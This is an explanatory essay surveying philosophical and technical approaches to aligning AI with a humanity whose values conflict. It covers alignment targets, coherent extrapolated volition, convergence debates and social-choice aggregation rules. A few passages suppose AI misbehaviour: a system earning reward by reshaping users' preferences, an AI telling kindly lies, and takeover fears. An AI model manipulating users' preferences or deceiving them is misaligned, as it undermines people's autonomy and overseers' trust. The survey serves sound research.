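# Aligning AI with humanity when human values conflict

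## What it would mean to align an AI with humanity

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. The companies that build chatbots work on this largely through preference training. People, or AI models standing in for them, judge which of two answers is better, and developers adjust the chatbot to give more answers like the preferred ones. Researchers usually describe the aim more broadly, as making AI act on "human values". But humans have no single set of values. They disagree about religion, property, sex and borders, they want things that cannot all happen at once, and some want other people to suffer.

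Much of the research doesn't say what values are or whose should count. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024. It found that 79 percent neither defined nor described values, 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91 percent named no particular group of people whose values should count. These figures are rough, because pairs of readers agreed only about 75 percent of the time on whether a paper defined values. The sample was also gathered by following citations from four well-known papers on learning from human feedback, which must raise the share that relies on preferences. The 91 percent is harder to explain by the sampling, because a paper on preference training can easily say whose preferences it used. One of those four papers did, stating that the language model GPT-3 had been aligned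 with a specific group, mostly the research team's own labellers and researchers.

### Aligned with what

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, point out that researchers disagree about what should be aligned and what it should be aligned with. Some want to align a model's behaviour on a task with what the developer intended. Others want to align the deployed system and its social setting with some idea of the public good. Those who fear that future AI will take control from people care about what such a system would ultimately optimize for. These aims can conflict. For example, reducing a model's factual errors makes it a more reliable tool but also a more capable one, which is unwelcome to someone who fears a takeover and sees no matching safeguards.

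The difficulty in aligning an AI with humanity is mostly in choosing the alignment target, which is what the system ought to be aligned with. Gabriel (2020) sets out six candidates in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, beginning with the simple case of one person and one system.

1. Instructions: the system does what the person tells it to do. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and got it.
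2. Expressed intentions: the system does what the person meant. This takes a good grasp of language and custom, and the person may still mean something foolish or cruel.
3. Revealed preferences: the system does what the person's behaviour shows that they prefer. Many different motives would explain the same behaviour, though, and people who have had little often learn to want little.
4. Informed preferences: the system does what the person would want if they were rational and well informed. Gabriel follows David Hume here in warning that full information is compatible with any end, including hurting others.
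5. Interests: the system does what is objectively good for the person, such as protecting their health, security and relationships. Theft may be in somebody's interest, and that does not entitle them to steal.
6. Values: the system does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it.

Gabriel favours the last, because moral principles can combine the others. A principle might let people direct the system as they please unless the result would harm someone else. The list gets much harder to use once "the person" becomes "humanity". Humanity gives no instructions and has no intentions. Preferences, interests and moral beliefs do exist, but they belong to some eight billion separate people. (Coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what people would agree in wanting if they knew more and had reflected longer, is an attempt to apply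 informed preferences to everybody at once.)

### Aligned with whom

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) applies economists' vocabulary to AI. The principal is the person or group on whose behalf an AI system acts. A person's preferences are a ranking of outcomes, such as A over B and B over C. A utility function gives every outcome a number, called its utility, for how strongly the person wants it. Some rankings can't be represented by a utility function. For example, someone who always puts safety first, and considers money only to break exact ties, has a clear ranking, but no utility function can reproduce it because no amount of money makes up for the smallest loss of safety.

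Korinek and Balwit then split alignment in two. Direct alignment means that the system does what its operator wants, regardless of the effect on anyone else. Social alignment means that the system's effects are acceptable to everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a developer named Ted wants his résumé-screening software to be free of racial bias, so he deletes race from the training data, but the software still infers it from names, addresses and schools. This is a failure of direct alignment because the software doesn't do what Ted wanted. Another developer, Mark, builds a model that maximizes engagement on a social network, finds out that it is sharply increasing political polarization, and leaves it running. The model does what Mark wanted but harms other people, so it fails at social alignment. Better engineering would help Ted but wouldn't change Mark's decision, so Korinek and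 Balwit look to social norms, markets and law to address failures of social alignment.

The operator is often not one person either. In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller imagines a household robot that serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. He also imagines an AI that gives tactical advice to an army platoon. The Pentagon bought it to win with few avoidable casualties. The lieutenant and sergeants who use it have careers and families to think of, and the ordinary soldiers have their own concerns. A few thousand civilians nearby have no say in its training.

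LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats this as a separate source of failure. He describes misalignment along three axes: the objectives a system optimizes, the information people have about it, and the principals whose interests it serves. A system could have a well-specified objective and be open to inspection, yet still be misaligned because it serves one group at another's expense. On this view, describing a system as aligned requires specifying whom it is aligned with. LaCroix expects misalignment to be worst when the "shareholders" (his broad term for those who build, deploy, regulate, use or profit from a system) are different people from the "stakeholders" who live with its effects. With predictive policing, for instance, residents of the neighbourhoods where the software sends officers are the least able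 to correct it.

### Three readings of "the values of humanity"

Aligning an AI with everyone could mean at least three things. It could mean aligning it with the values that every person holds. It could mean aligning it with some combination of what each person values, which requires an aggregation rule, a procedure such as voting that turns many people's preferences into one choice or ranking. Or it could mean aligning it with terms that everyone could accept while continuing to disagree, perhaps because a fair procedure produced them. An objection to one reading often doesn't apply to the others. For example, a vote can produce a winner even when there is nothing that all the voters want.

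LaCroix argues that the set of preferences all principals share shrinks quickly as their number grows, and that for specific preferences it ends up "effectively empty" because people value conflicting things. If 99 percent of people hold some value, the chance that everyone in a random group of 100 holds it is about 37 percent. For a group of 1,000, it is roughly one in 23,000. LaCroix says that what remains shared is abstract talk of justice, fairness or welfare, which is too coarse to serve as an objective for a machine.

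The obvious reply is that nearly everybody shares some broad aims, above all not being killed. Gabriel reports that many human rights theorists find practical agreement across societies that individuals deserve some protection from physical violence. Miller, who is generally pessimistic about consensus, grants in the comments on his post that most people in most cultures consider murder worse than assault, and assault worse than theft.

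Some people, however, reject even the values that nearly everybody shares. Miller gives the example of groups that favour human extinction, among which he counts anti-natalists (who think it wrong to bring children into the world) and ecological extremists. He says that to them, an aligned AI would be one that served their mission. An anti-natalist can hope that humanity dies out through childlessness and still object to killing anyone, so they may share a ban on killing with everyone else even though they reject "humanity should continue". Someone who wants a plague to wipe out humanity rejects both. It is surely right to keep the ban despite that person's objection, but whoever does so is no longer relying only on values that all humans share. They have judged that some values do not count, and they need a reason for that other than unanimity.

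People who all say "I do not want to be killed" also agree less than the shared sentence suggests. Two soldiers in opposite trenches would both say it, but each would be talking about his own life.

Even so, LaCroix's dilemma seems too strict, because a ban on killing is both widely shared and specific enough to be useful. People will argue about war and assisted dying, but the ban plainly excludes an AI that kills everyone. It doesn't determine how a system should choose among the remaining options. Gabriel sees the same trade-off within human rights, where duties not to harm people have wide support but limited scope, while rights to goods such as health care offer more guidance but have less support. A commenter under Miller's post argued that the world could improve in ways that would please almost everyone, starting with saving a person who is dying of cancer. Miller replied that a great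 many people think mortality is natural and good, and might regard an AI that invented regenerative medicine as misaligned with their deepest values. LaCroix therefore seems right that a complete objective for an AI can't be both widely shared and useful, but hasn't shown that a minimum set of shared limits is impossible.

One can also defend a minimum without claiming that everyone agrees to it. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, accept that there is no single humanity to align with, and still want a non-negotiable floor of competence within the bounds of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Their ground is that some values produce societies that fail. That is a judgment about which values are good, and people whose values fall below the floor will dispute it. (Lawfulness also demands different things in different countries.)

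### Kinds of conflict

How much a disagreement matters for an AI depends on what people disagree about. In a conflict of taste, such as when one user likes curt answers and another likes chatty ones, neither thinks the other is mistaken. In a conflict of interest, one side's gain is the other's loss, as when a landlord and a tenant disagree over the rent, though they may share every moral belief. In a conflict of moral belief, such as whether people may kill animals for food, each side thinks the other is wrong, and paying the losing side will not usually settle it. Gabriel uses the psychologist Joshua Greene's phrase "the tragedy of common sense morality" for fights between decent people who hold different views of what is right.

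Malice is a wish that someone be harmed for its own sake. It is easy to confuse with a ruthless conflict of interest, in which harm is only a means to something else. A robber who would injure a guard to reach the safe is just as happy to find the guard on holiday, while someone who hates the guard still wants the guard hurt. More wealth or better planning can often resolve the robber's conflict with the guard, but can satisfy the hater only if the guard is hurt. Real disputes mix all of these, and a war over a province can involve farmland, a holy site and revenge.

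Whether people need a common answer matters just as much. A decision is separable when each group can have its own outcome without affecting the others, and shared when everyone must live with the same outcome. In *Scopes of Alignment*, Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) distinguish systems by whether they serve a single person, a small group, a community or all of humanity. They suggest that a well-chosen narrower audience may avoid conflicts that a wider one would create. In their hypothetical example, an AI that supports mental health counselling could stress openness and individual therapy in the United States, and family and social harmony in China. Neither version need affect the other's clients. Decisions about how much carbon to put into the atmosphere, or whether to release an engineered virus, are shared. Gabriel doubts that advanced AI will divide neatly by country. He notes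 that governments have shaped the internet locally, but its basic protocols still have consequences everywhere.

The boundary depends on what counts as "affecting" someone, and many people have preferences about the sexuality or private behaviour of strangers. If a believer's distress at what happens in another city counts as an effect on him, almost nothing is separable. If it doesn't count, someone has decided that his moral beliefs carry no weight outside his own group, and he may well feel that he has lost the argument.

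### Finding the target, and keeping it

Even if people settled how to treat all these conflicts, a developer would still not have a usable target. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) separates three specification problems. The normative problem is to decide what the target should be. The epistemic problem is to find out what people want and what an action will lead to. The dynamic problem is that the target changes over time.

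Großmann's example of the epistemic problem is an AI that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds. As far as anyone knows, the work is harmless. But if a new pathogen turns out to rely on a closely related interaction, the same skill could help make a weapon. No survey of people's values would have revealed this risk. As for the dynamic problem, views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech have changed a lot within a few decades, and he stresses that AI may itself contribute to such changes. He calls it "performative target shift" when a system's actions alter the preferences by which people will later judge it. For example, talking to AI systems every day might make people more willing to let such systems act on their own. If developers reward a system for satisfying users, it could then earn that reward by changing users' preferences.

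Only the normative problem comes from disagreement between people. Even an AI that served a single hermit would face the other two, so they would remain if people agreed. Großmann also argues that fair procedures for choosing principles only relocate the normative problem, since people must then define a fair procedure.

Großmann concludes that alignment is not well defined. That is a fair criticism of the phrase "human values", but it would be too strong for a target that someone writes down in advance. He accepts that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives. He also insists that people judge misalignment against a target fixed beforehand, because otherwise they can relabel almost any bad outcome as unintended.

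### Measuring misalignment without a single target

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) shows how to measure how misaligned a population is without saying what it ought to want. It adapts a model that social scientists built for public controversies. The model starts with a set of agents, who may be people, AI systems or both, and a set of problem areas, such as grocery shopping or road safety. In each area an agent holds at most one goal, and an agent with no goal conflicts with nobody there. The model assigns each pair of goals a probability of being incompatible. Misalignment in an area is the probability that two different agents, picked at random, hold incompatible goals.

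When every goal completely excludes every other, this reduces to counting pairs. Write |A| for the number of agents and |A_g| for the number who hold goal g. Then

misalignment = (sum of 2 × |A_g| × |A_g′| over all pairs of different goals) ÷ (|A| × (|A| − 1)).

Suppose 100 people are split into groups of 40, 35 and 25, with three incompatible goals. If we draw two people at random and allow the same person to be drawn twice, the chance that both draws land in the same group is 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25², or 0.345, so the chance of a conflict is 0.655. The 2024 version of *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* gives the same result because its formula divides by the square of the population. The 2025 formula requires two different people and gives 6,550 ÷ 9,900, or 0.662. In a large population the difference disappears, and the score for three equal groups approaches two thirds, so these 100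 people are about as divided as three groups can be.

The count can include an AI in the same way as a person. If the AI adopts the largest group's goal, it conflicts with 60 of the 100 people. If it adopts the smallest group's goal, it conflicts with 75. Counting these conflicts shows whom the AI is aligned with and doesn't require defining humanity's values.

The full model also gives each agent a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it cares about each area. Kierans and colleagues multiply each conflict by the geometric mean of the two agents' weights (the square root of their product), then average over the areas. They apply this to a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommendation system. Misalignment is 0.09 for groceries, where all three roughly want a quick sale, and 0.42 for household goods, where the system tempts the customer into late-night impulse purchases. The average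 is 0.26. They chose the weights and conflict values themselves, so the example illustrates how the model behaves but doesn't measure misalignment in a real shop.

The score depends on how many pairs of people conflict and how much they care, but it has no separate term for how bad the outcome would be. If one person wants everyone dead and the other 99 want to live, with every weight at its maximum, the 2025 formula gives 0.02. If the same 100 people are split evenly between two incompatible lunch menus, with a weight of only 0.1 each, it gives 0.05.

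## What people would want after reflection

Some of people's goals rest on mistakes, though counting conflicts treats them all as fixed. Two neighbours might fight over a dam because one wrongly believes it is about to burst. If enough human conflict is like that, an AI could serve everybody by acting on what they would want if they corrected their mistakes. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed this as the goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The proposal, CEV for short, remains the standard example of a single alignment target for all of humanity.

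### One person's volition

Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense of the word, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. To work this out, a helper needs a model of Fred's mind and a way to change that model, which here means adding one fact.

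The full procedure changes the model in four ways. It adds knowledge, as with the diamond. It lets people think faster. Someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a simpler way after another week's thought. It makes people more like the people they wish they were. It also lets them grow up further together, because people form their views around others, not "alone in a padded cell".

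Making people more like who they wish to be can remove a real desire that knowing more and thinking faster might not. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but rationalises the decision by saying that Steve is a danger to others. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow his own. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Gabriel, following Hume, warned that a fully informed person may still want to hurt others. Yudkowsky can answer this in Fred's case only because Fred wishes he hated less, and someone proud of their hatred would keep it through this step.

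Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

- Spread is unpredictability. If Fred has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can forecast, his volition about bananas is spread out.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred is muddled if he would reject a banana when he got one and complain when he didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument first. At a long distance, he would find the result incomprehensible.

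Yudkowsky thinks people who act on someone else's behalf should stay close to what that person currently wants. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend or a politician should accept his answer. Yudkowsky would let a superintelligence go further, because he bases the limit on humans' unreliable guesswork and their evolved urge to meddle in other people's lives. CEV therefore gives a machine more freedom than he would give any human, and its safety depends on how accurately the machine predicts what people would want.

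### How CEV scores agreement

To predict what humanity as a whole would want, the AI would model every living person this way, along with how they would influence one another. This would require a great deal of knowledge, but Yudkowsky hopes a population will be easier to forecast than a person. For example, an AI might be 99 percent confident that 78 to 82 percent of extrapolated people would accept some proposition, without knowing whether any particular person would.

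The AI then looks for coherence, which Yudkowsky defines as strong agreement between many extrapolated volitions that are neither muddled nor spread on the issue, with no strong disagreement. Coherence increases as more people agree and as they feel more strongly or hold more settled convictions. Active disagreement reduces it, though muddled opposition counts for less.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) differs from a majority vote because it also considers how strong and clear people's wishes are. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear wish of 10 percent of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled wish of 60 percent. He gives no formula, but as an illustration, suppose a group's weight is its percentage of the population times a number between 0 and 1 for how strong and clear its wish is. The 60 percent at 0.1 would then weigh 6, and the 10 percent at 0.9 would weigh 9. Any real formula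 would have to compare how strongly different people want things, which is hard even for people as they are. CEV therefore includes a rule for aggregating the wishes of idealised people, as well as a search for values that everyone shares.

Yudkowsky wants the agreement an AI needs before acting to grow with how many possible futures the action would close off. Preventing something therefore takes less agreement than bringing it about, because ruling out one of a hundred futures leaves ninety-nine, while insisting on one closes off all the others. He also wants distant, uncertain volitions to carry more weight against an action than for one. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our far-future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That is a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake now, but a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying the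 cheesecakes that exist.

Yudkowsky expresses doubts about these rules in the same essay. He means CEV as a starting procedure, used mainly to find out what procedure people would want instead. If replacing it took very broad agreement, humanity could be stuck with the programmers' first attempt, so he suggests that a strong enough majority might need the power to rewrite it entirely. But this would also let a large majority remove the protection against control by a large majority. He calls it "a real possibility" that 80 percent of extrapolated people would vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. He still refuses to write in a bill of rights, saying that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. As a safeguard, he proposes a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or stop it.

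### Where wishes do not cohere

Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may turn out to want nothing coherent, and says that programmers must not force an answer by asking a different question. In a remark quoted on the discussion site LessWrong, he explains that "coherent" describes the parts of the result that the AI should act on, not the whole result. Where people would want different things, the AI should keep acceptable options open and let them decide.

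If the overall picture of what people would want after reflection is too chaotic, the AI must call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess, so that the attempt fails visibly and safely. Before that, Yudkowsky allows it to extrapolate further or try the steps in one other order. If neither produces agreement, it gives up.

*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on Arbital, a reference website that covered AI alignment, illustrates this with pizza. Suppose extrapolated people agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips, but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent the paperclips and leave the toppings alone. If the calculation finds no coherent wish even to avoid the paperclips, the article advises suspecting that somebody has chosen a silly definition of volition. That is sensible, but it shows that developers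 would judge the procedure partly by whether it gave answers they already expected. The article also warns against trying a dozen definitions, because the one that finally passed would probably be the one with the best-hidden flaws.

### Agreeing on the method

People who would never agree on a result might still agree on a method for reaching one. In Arbital's example, two scientists called Millikan and Nannikan disagree about the mass of the electron by a factor of a million. Neither would let an AI use the other's figure, and a compromise halfway between would satisfy neither. They could still agree to have the AI weigh the evidence by standard rules of probability. Similarly, people with different moral views might all accept an AI that works out what everyone would want on reflection.

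Yudkowsky had made the same point with a story in 2004. Some al-Qaeda programmers, afraid that their own errors might ruin the future of Islam, ask what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence. He would ignore advice to obey the Qur'an, but he might accept advice to extrapolate everyone's volition, and they decide to follow that advice too. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes a story of this kind, about fundamentalists and an atheist, in which the two sides discover that they share a single extrapolated volition. In Yudkowsky's version, they agree only on a procedure, which the programmers support because they think reflection will lead everyone to Islam.

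People may not keep an agreement like that once they see the AI's result. Arbital concedes that it is easier to reach before there is a result, and imagines ancient Greeks who peek at theirs and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. The comparison with physics also makes CEV look more convincing than it should, because Millikan and Nannikan both think that there is a true mass and that experiments reveal it. A believer who regards doubt as a temptation has no similar reason to think that a cleverer, better-read version of himself would be closer to the truth.

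Arbital doesn't recommend CEV for a first advanced AI, because such a system would act on its own with no fixed end point, its goal refers back to itself, and even "know more" is a complicated phrase that involves value judgments. It recommends that the first system carry out limited tasks that people give it, and says rival groups could promise each other to attempt CEV later. Kazeev and Phan object that CEV is of no use until someone has solved the whole extrapolation problem. Their non-negotiable floor requires accuracy and competence, which any extrapolation already needs and which developers can check today. The floor also rules out kindly lies, which an AI that followed CEV would tell if it concluded that idealised humanity approved of them.

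### Whether reflection brings people together

Yudkowsky gives two main reasons to expect some coherence. The first is that many disagreements come from factual errors, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have, and extrapolation reduces all of these. The second is that hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. He offers no data for this, and a hatred that most people share would also add up.

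Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, think that appeals to what people would want after reflection depend mostly on a hidden premise, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It holds that rational agents would end up with the same values if they had enough time, information and reasoning ability, and were free from bias and coercion. They compare it to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They suspect AI safety could likewise do without the axiom.

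Leibo and colleagues oppose aligning AI with what people would want if they knew more, partly because they say some disagreements persist however much education, information and time people get. They also argue that people differ over what counts as a good argument. One community trusts repeated experiments, and another trusts scripture, its elders or a consensus of its members. Whoever programs "if we knew more" must decide which of these produces knowledge, and that choice may already settle what the extrapolated people believe. Treating the remaining differences as noise could then become a way of coercing people who still disagree. Leibo and colleagues prefer to manage disagreement through institutions and local norms.

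The empirical point is weaker than it looks, because nobody has ever observed people under anything like Yudkowsky's conditions. A university degree is a small step compared with knowing everything that a superintelligence knows. But the same gap means that there is no good evidence for convergence either. The point about standards of argument is more damaging, though it applies unevenly. When somebody opens box B, believers in experiment and believers in scripture will both see the diamond. They have no such box to open for the question of whether God forbids lending at interest. (Leibo and colleagues go as far as largely giving up the distinction between fact and opinion, which their argument doesn't seem to need.)

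They also attack a stronger claim than CEV requires. Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely" that there was a single grand theory of morality for everyone to find, and his procedure includes a way to handle disagreement. But the procedure is worth running only if people converge on enough.

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) gives a separate reason to doubt that people would agree after reflection. People now agree that health and wealth are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may hide different ultimate aims. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who start from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whichever way they go, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction puts them far apart. This analogy assumes that reflection is at least partly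 a random walk. If good arguments pull people towards the same view, longer reflection would bring them closer, so the analogy shows only that present agreement is weak evidence of agreement after reflection.

Utilitarians are a more concrete example, because they are already unusually willing to follow arguments to strange conclusions. Classical utilitarians want the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. Negative utilitarians give priority to reducing suffering, and the strictest of them deny that any amount of happiness can make up for it. The website Reducing Suffering describes a universe that contains only Bob, who is glad to exist, and Alice, who wishes she had never been born. To decide whether it would be better if neither existed, a classical utilitarian would weigh Bob's happiness against Alice's misery. A strict negative utilitarian would say it would be better, however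 happy Bob was. The two could disagree even if they both knew everything about Alice and Bob.

Argument doesn't obviously help them either. One classical utilitarian defence is that if tiny pleasures really are as intense as a set of pinpricks, they must outweigh the pinpricks. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out in reply that this assumes pleasure can outweigh pain, and that a negative utilitarian could run the same argument in reverse. In *why do you reject negative utilitarianism*, a forum post, a negative utilitarian asks whether anyone can teach them to see good experiences as valuable in themselves. The request suggests that this person is willing to change their mind but hasn't yet found a reason to, though a much longer or cleverer discussion might produce one.

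Even people who all accept classical utilitarianism might want different things after reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that they would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or computer produce those experiences most efficiently. They call these the "free parameters" of ethics, and doubt that people who start with different intuitions would set them all the same way.

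### The choice of idealisation

The result of reflection also depends on how much weight a person gives to their first intuitions or to a simple theory, and on how far they may drift from their present views. Yudkowsky's conditions, which include knowing more and being more the person one wishes to be, can conflict. For example, a man might wish his faith were stronger, when learning more would weaken it and becoming more the person he wishes to be would strengthen it. If the AI adds the knowledge first, he may lose the wish for stronger faith before the AI acts on it. If it strengthens his faith first, he may see the same facts as a test of it. Either result could fairly be called what he would want on reflection, and the programmers would decide between them by choosing the order.

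Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard. He hopes that one would stand out, and is otherwise content as long as the result is a nice place to live. That is reasonable if both outcomes are good, but people who lose by the choice may not agree that they are. His search for a definition that produces agreement doesn't remove the problem, because the definition that best brings a religious man into agreement with his neighbours may not be the one that reflects his values most accurately.

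Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. He doubts that an idealised self can have the final say even for one person. He identifies problems of circularity and indeterminacy, and also objects to what he calls passivity, because people partly have to decide who they would become and can't just wait to discover it. He concludes that people can choose to treat various hypothetical selves as authoritative to different degrees. If so, running CEV presupposes a decision about which hypothetical people to obey, and humanity hasn't made that decision.

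Designers must also choose whom to extrapolate. Arbital's version counts every living person equally and lets them decide whether to include animals, the dead or anybody else. A commenter there lists rival schemes, such as weighting people by their present influence or counting everyone who has ever lived, and doubts that any of them is the obvious choice. The commenter also notes that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. Arbital mainly replies that equal weight for the living is a simple line to draw and the least likely to start a fight. This political argument for the starting point may be a good one, but it comes from outside the extrapolation procedure.

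### How much partial agreement settles

The best defence of CEV is that it doesn't need most of this agreement. In the discussion of *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, a defender expects people to converge on whether slavery is bad, but much less on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla. The defender argues that questions like slavery are the ones that matter for CEV, and that individuals can settle matters of taste for themselves.

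The behaviour of recent AI systems is another reason for optimism. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, the researcher davidad judges that AI systems now understand human values and can reflect on themselves well enough that they are probably "in the right basin". He doesn't mean that the systems of 2026 would oversee a critical transition flawlessly. If he is right, predicting volitions has become more feasible than it was in 2004. But Alice and Bob may still disagree even if an AI understands both their values perfectly. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which treats CEV as a forerunner of its own approach, doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent end point, and aims instead for many actors pursuing different goals.

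If people agreed only partly after reflection, their agreement would settle some of an AI's choices and leave others open. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, which proposes a replacement for CEV, observes that human moral intuitions give only an approximate partial ordering, one that ranks some pairs of outcomes and not others, so a great many utility functions fit them equally well. Suppose there are three possible futures: X, in which humanity dies out; Y, in which it stays small and has little suffering; and Z, in which it fills the galaxy with mostly happy people, some of whom suffer terribly. Nearly everyone on reflection ranks X last, but they split over Y and Z. The AI should then prevent X, but the agreement gives it no basis for choosing between Y and Z, because a utility function that scores Y at 10 and Z at 5 fits the agreement as well as one that scores them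 the other way round.

People can each choose their own pizza toppings, so an AI can leave that decision open. It can't leave the choice between Y and Z open in the same way, because everyone shares the outcome. If the AI doesn't intervene, whoever first sends out enough spacecraft may choose Z for everyone. If it stops the spacecraft so that people can keep deliberating, those who prefer Y get what they want for as long as the deliberation lasts. A delay may still be worthwhile despite this, particularly if people might agree later. But if they have already reflected as far as the procedure allows, waiting won't bring further agreement.

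Partial convergence would therefore be very valuable. An AI guided by it could rule out extinction and slavery, correct wishes that rest on factual mistakes, and leave people alone where their choices don't conflict. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't consider this enough, because they ask how humanity could reach a nearly best future. They place more hope in trade between people who still disagree. Their objection doesn't undermine CEV's more modest aim of preventing disasters. But where people still want incompatible things after reflection and must live with one outcome, the AI would need a rule for weighing their wishes against each other.

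## Rules for combining conflicting preferences

To weigh people's wishes against each other, an AI needs an aggregation rule, and its designers have many to choose from. Reasonable rules can give different answers even when nobody disputes what each person wants. Suppose 100 people share an island, and an AI system will run it under one of three plans, X, Y or Z. (These letters are new, and have nothing to do with the three futures above.) Everyone must live under the same plan. The people fall into three groups with these utilities:

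| Group | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 35 people | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 25 people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

The 35 would be almost as happy with Z as with Y. The other two groups care mostly about getting their favourite.

### Majorities that go in a circle

The obvious method is to hold a majority vote on each pair of plans. X beats Y by 65 to 35, because the 40 and the 25 both prefer it. Y beats Z by 75 to 25, but Z beats X by 60 to 40. Whichever plan the AI picks, a majority would prefer a different one. Each islander's ranking is consistent, so the inconsistency comes from combining them. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

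According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, majority cycles are probable in large electorates if every combination of rankings is equally likely, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority votes never cycle if the options lie along a line, such as tax rates from low to high, each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, and the number of voters is odd. The median voter's favourite then beats every other option. The island's three plans can't be arranged along such a line, because nobody would then rank the middle plan last, and each plan is somebody's last choice.

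Discussion may help people see a question in terms of one shared dimension. Experiments that recorded people's rankings before and after group deliberation are consistent with this, though the evidence is limited. Discussion seems less likely to have this effect for a decision about the long-term future, where the options differ in many ways at once.

### Five rules, five answers

**Plurality** gives each person one vote for their favourite, so X wins with 40. Rankings below first place don't count, so an option can win with 34 percent of the vote even if the other 66 percent rank it last.

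**The Borda count**, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. Y wins with 110 points, against 105 for X and 85 for Z, partly because only 25 people rank it last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable options over ones with narrower but stronger support, and notes the old complaint that this rewards blandness. (Under ideal conditions, the usual form of preference training ranks answers the same way.) On the island, though, Y is less acceptable than its score suggests, because 40 of its points come from people who value it at only 0.2. A second place earns one point however far it is behind the favourite.

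**The sum of utilities** picks Z, with 56.5 against 45 for X and 43 for Y. This rule does take into account that the 35 would hardly mind Z. But Z is the worst possible result for the 40, the largest group.

**A maximal lottery** chooses a plan at random, using probabilities such that no rival plan beats the lottery on average in majority votes. Here X gets 50 percent, Y 20 percent and Z 30 percent. Against Y, the lottery draws X half the time, and X leads Y by 30 votes. It draws Z 30 percent of the time, and Z trails Y by 50. The average lead over Y is 0.5 × 30 − 0.3 × 50, which is zero. The same calculation gives zero against X and Z. The lottery resolves the cycle without measuring how strongly people feel, so it can't give strong feelings extra weight.

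**The worst-off rule** makes the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. Each plan on its own leaves some group with a utility of 0, so the rule ranks all three equally. If a lottery chooses the plan, the best probabilities are 7/15 for X, 2/15 for Y and 6/15 for Z. Each group then has an expected utility of about 0.49, and any other probabilities would leave at least one group with less. The rule ignores group size, so the lottery would be the same if the groups had 98, 1 and 1 members.

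Both lotteries are fair only before the draw. If the islanders could change plans every year, they could follow each plan for a share of the years equal to its probability. But if the decision is irreversible, one group will live permanently under its least favourite plan, and having had a chance at a better one may not comfort it much.

### Arrow's theorem

One might hope that a cleverer rule would avoid all these faults. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that there is a limit to this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that a rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking might have to meet:

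- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings people have.
- Ordering: the result is a complete ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- Unanimity (the "weak Pareto" condition): if everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of X against Y depends only on how each person ranks X against Y, and not on where they put Z.
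- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose every strict preference automatically becomes the group's.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five.

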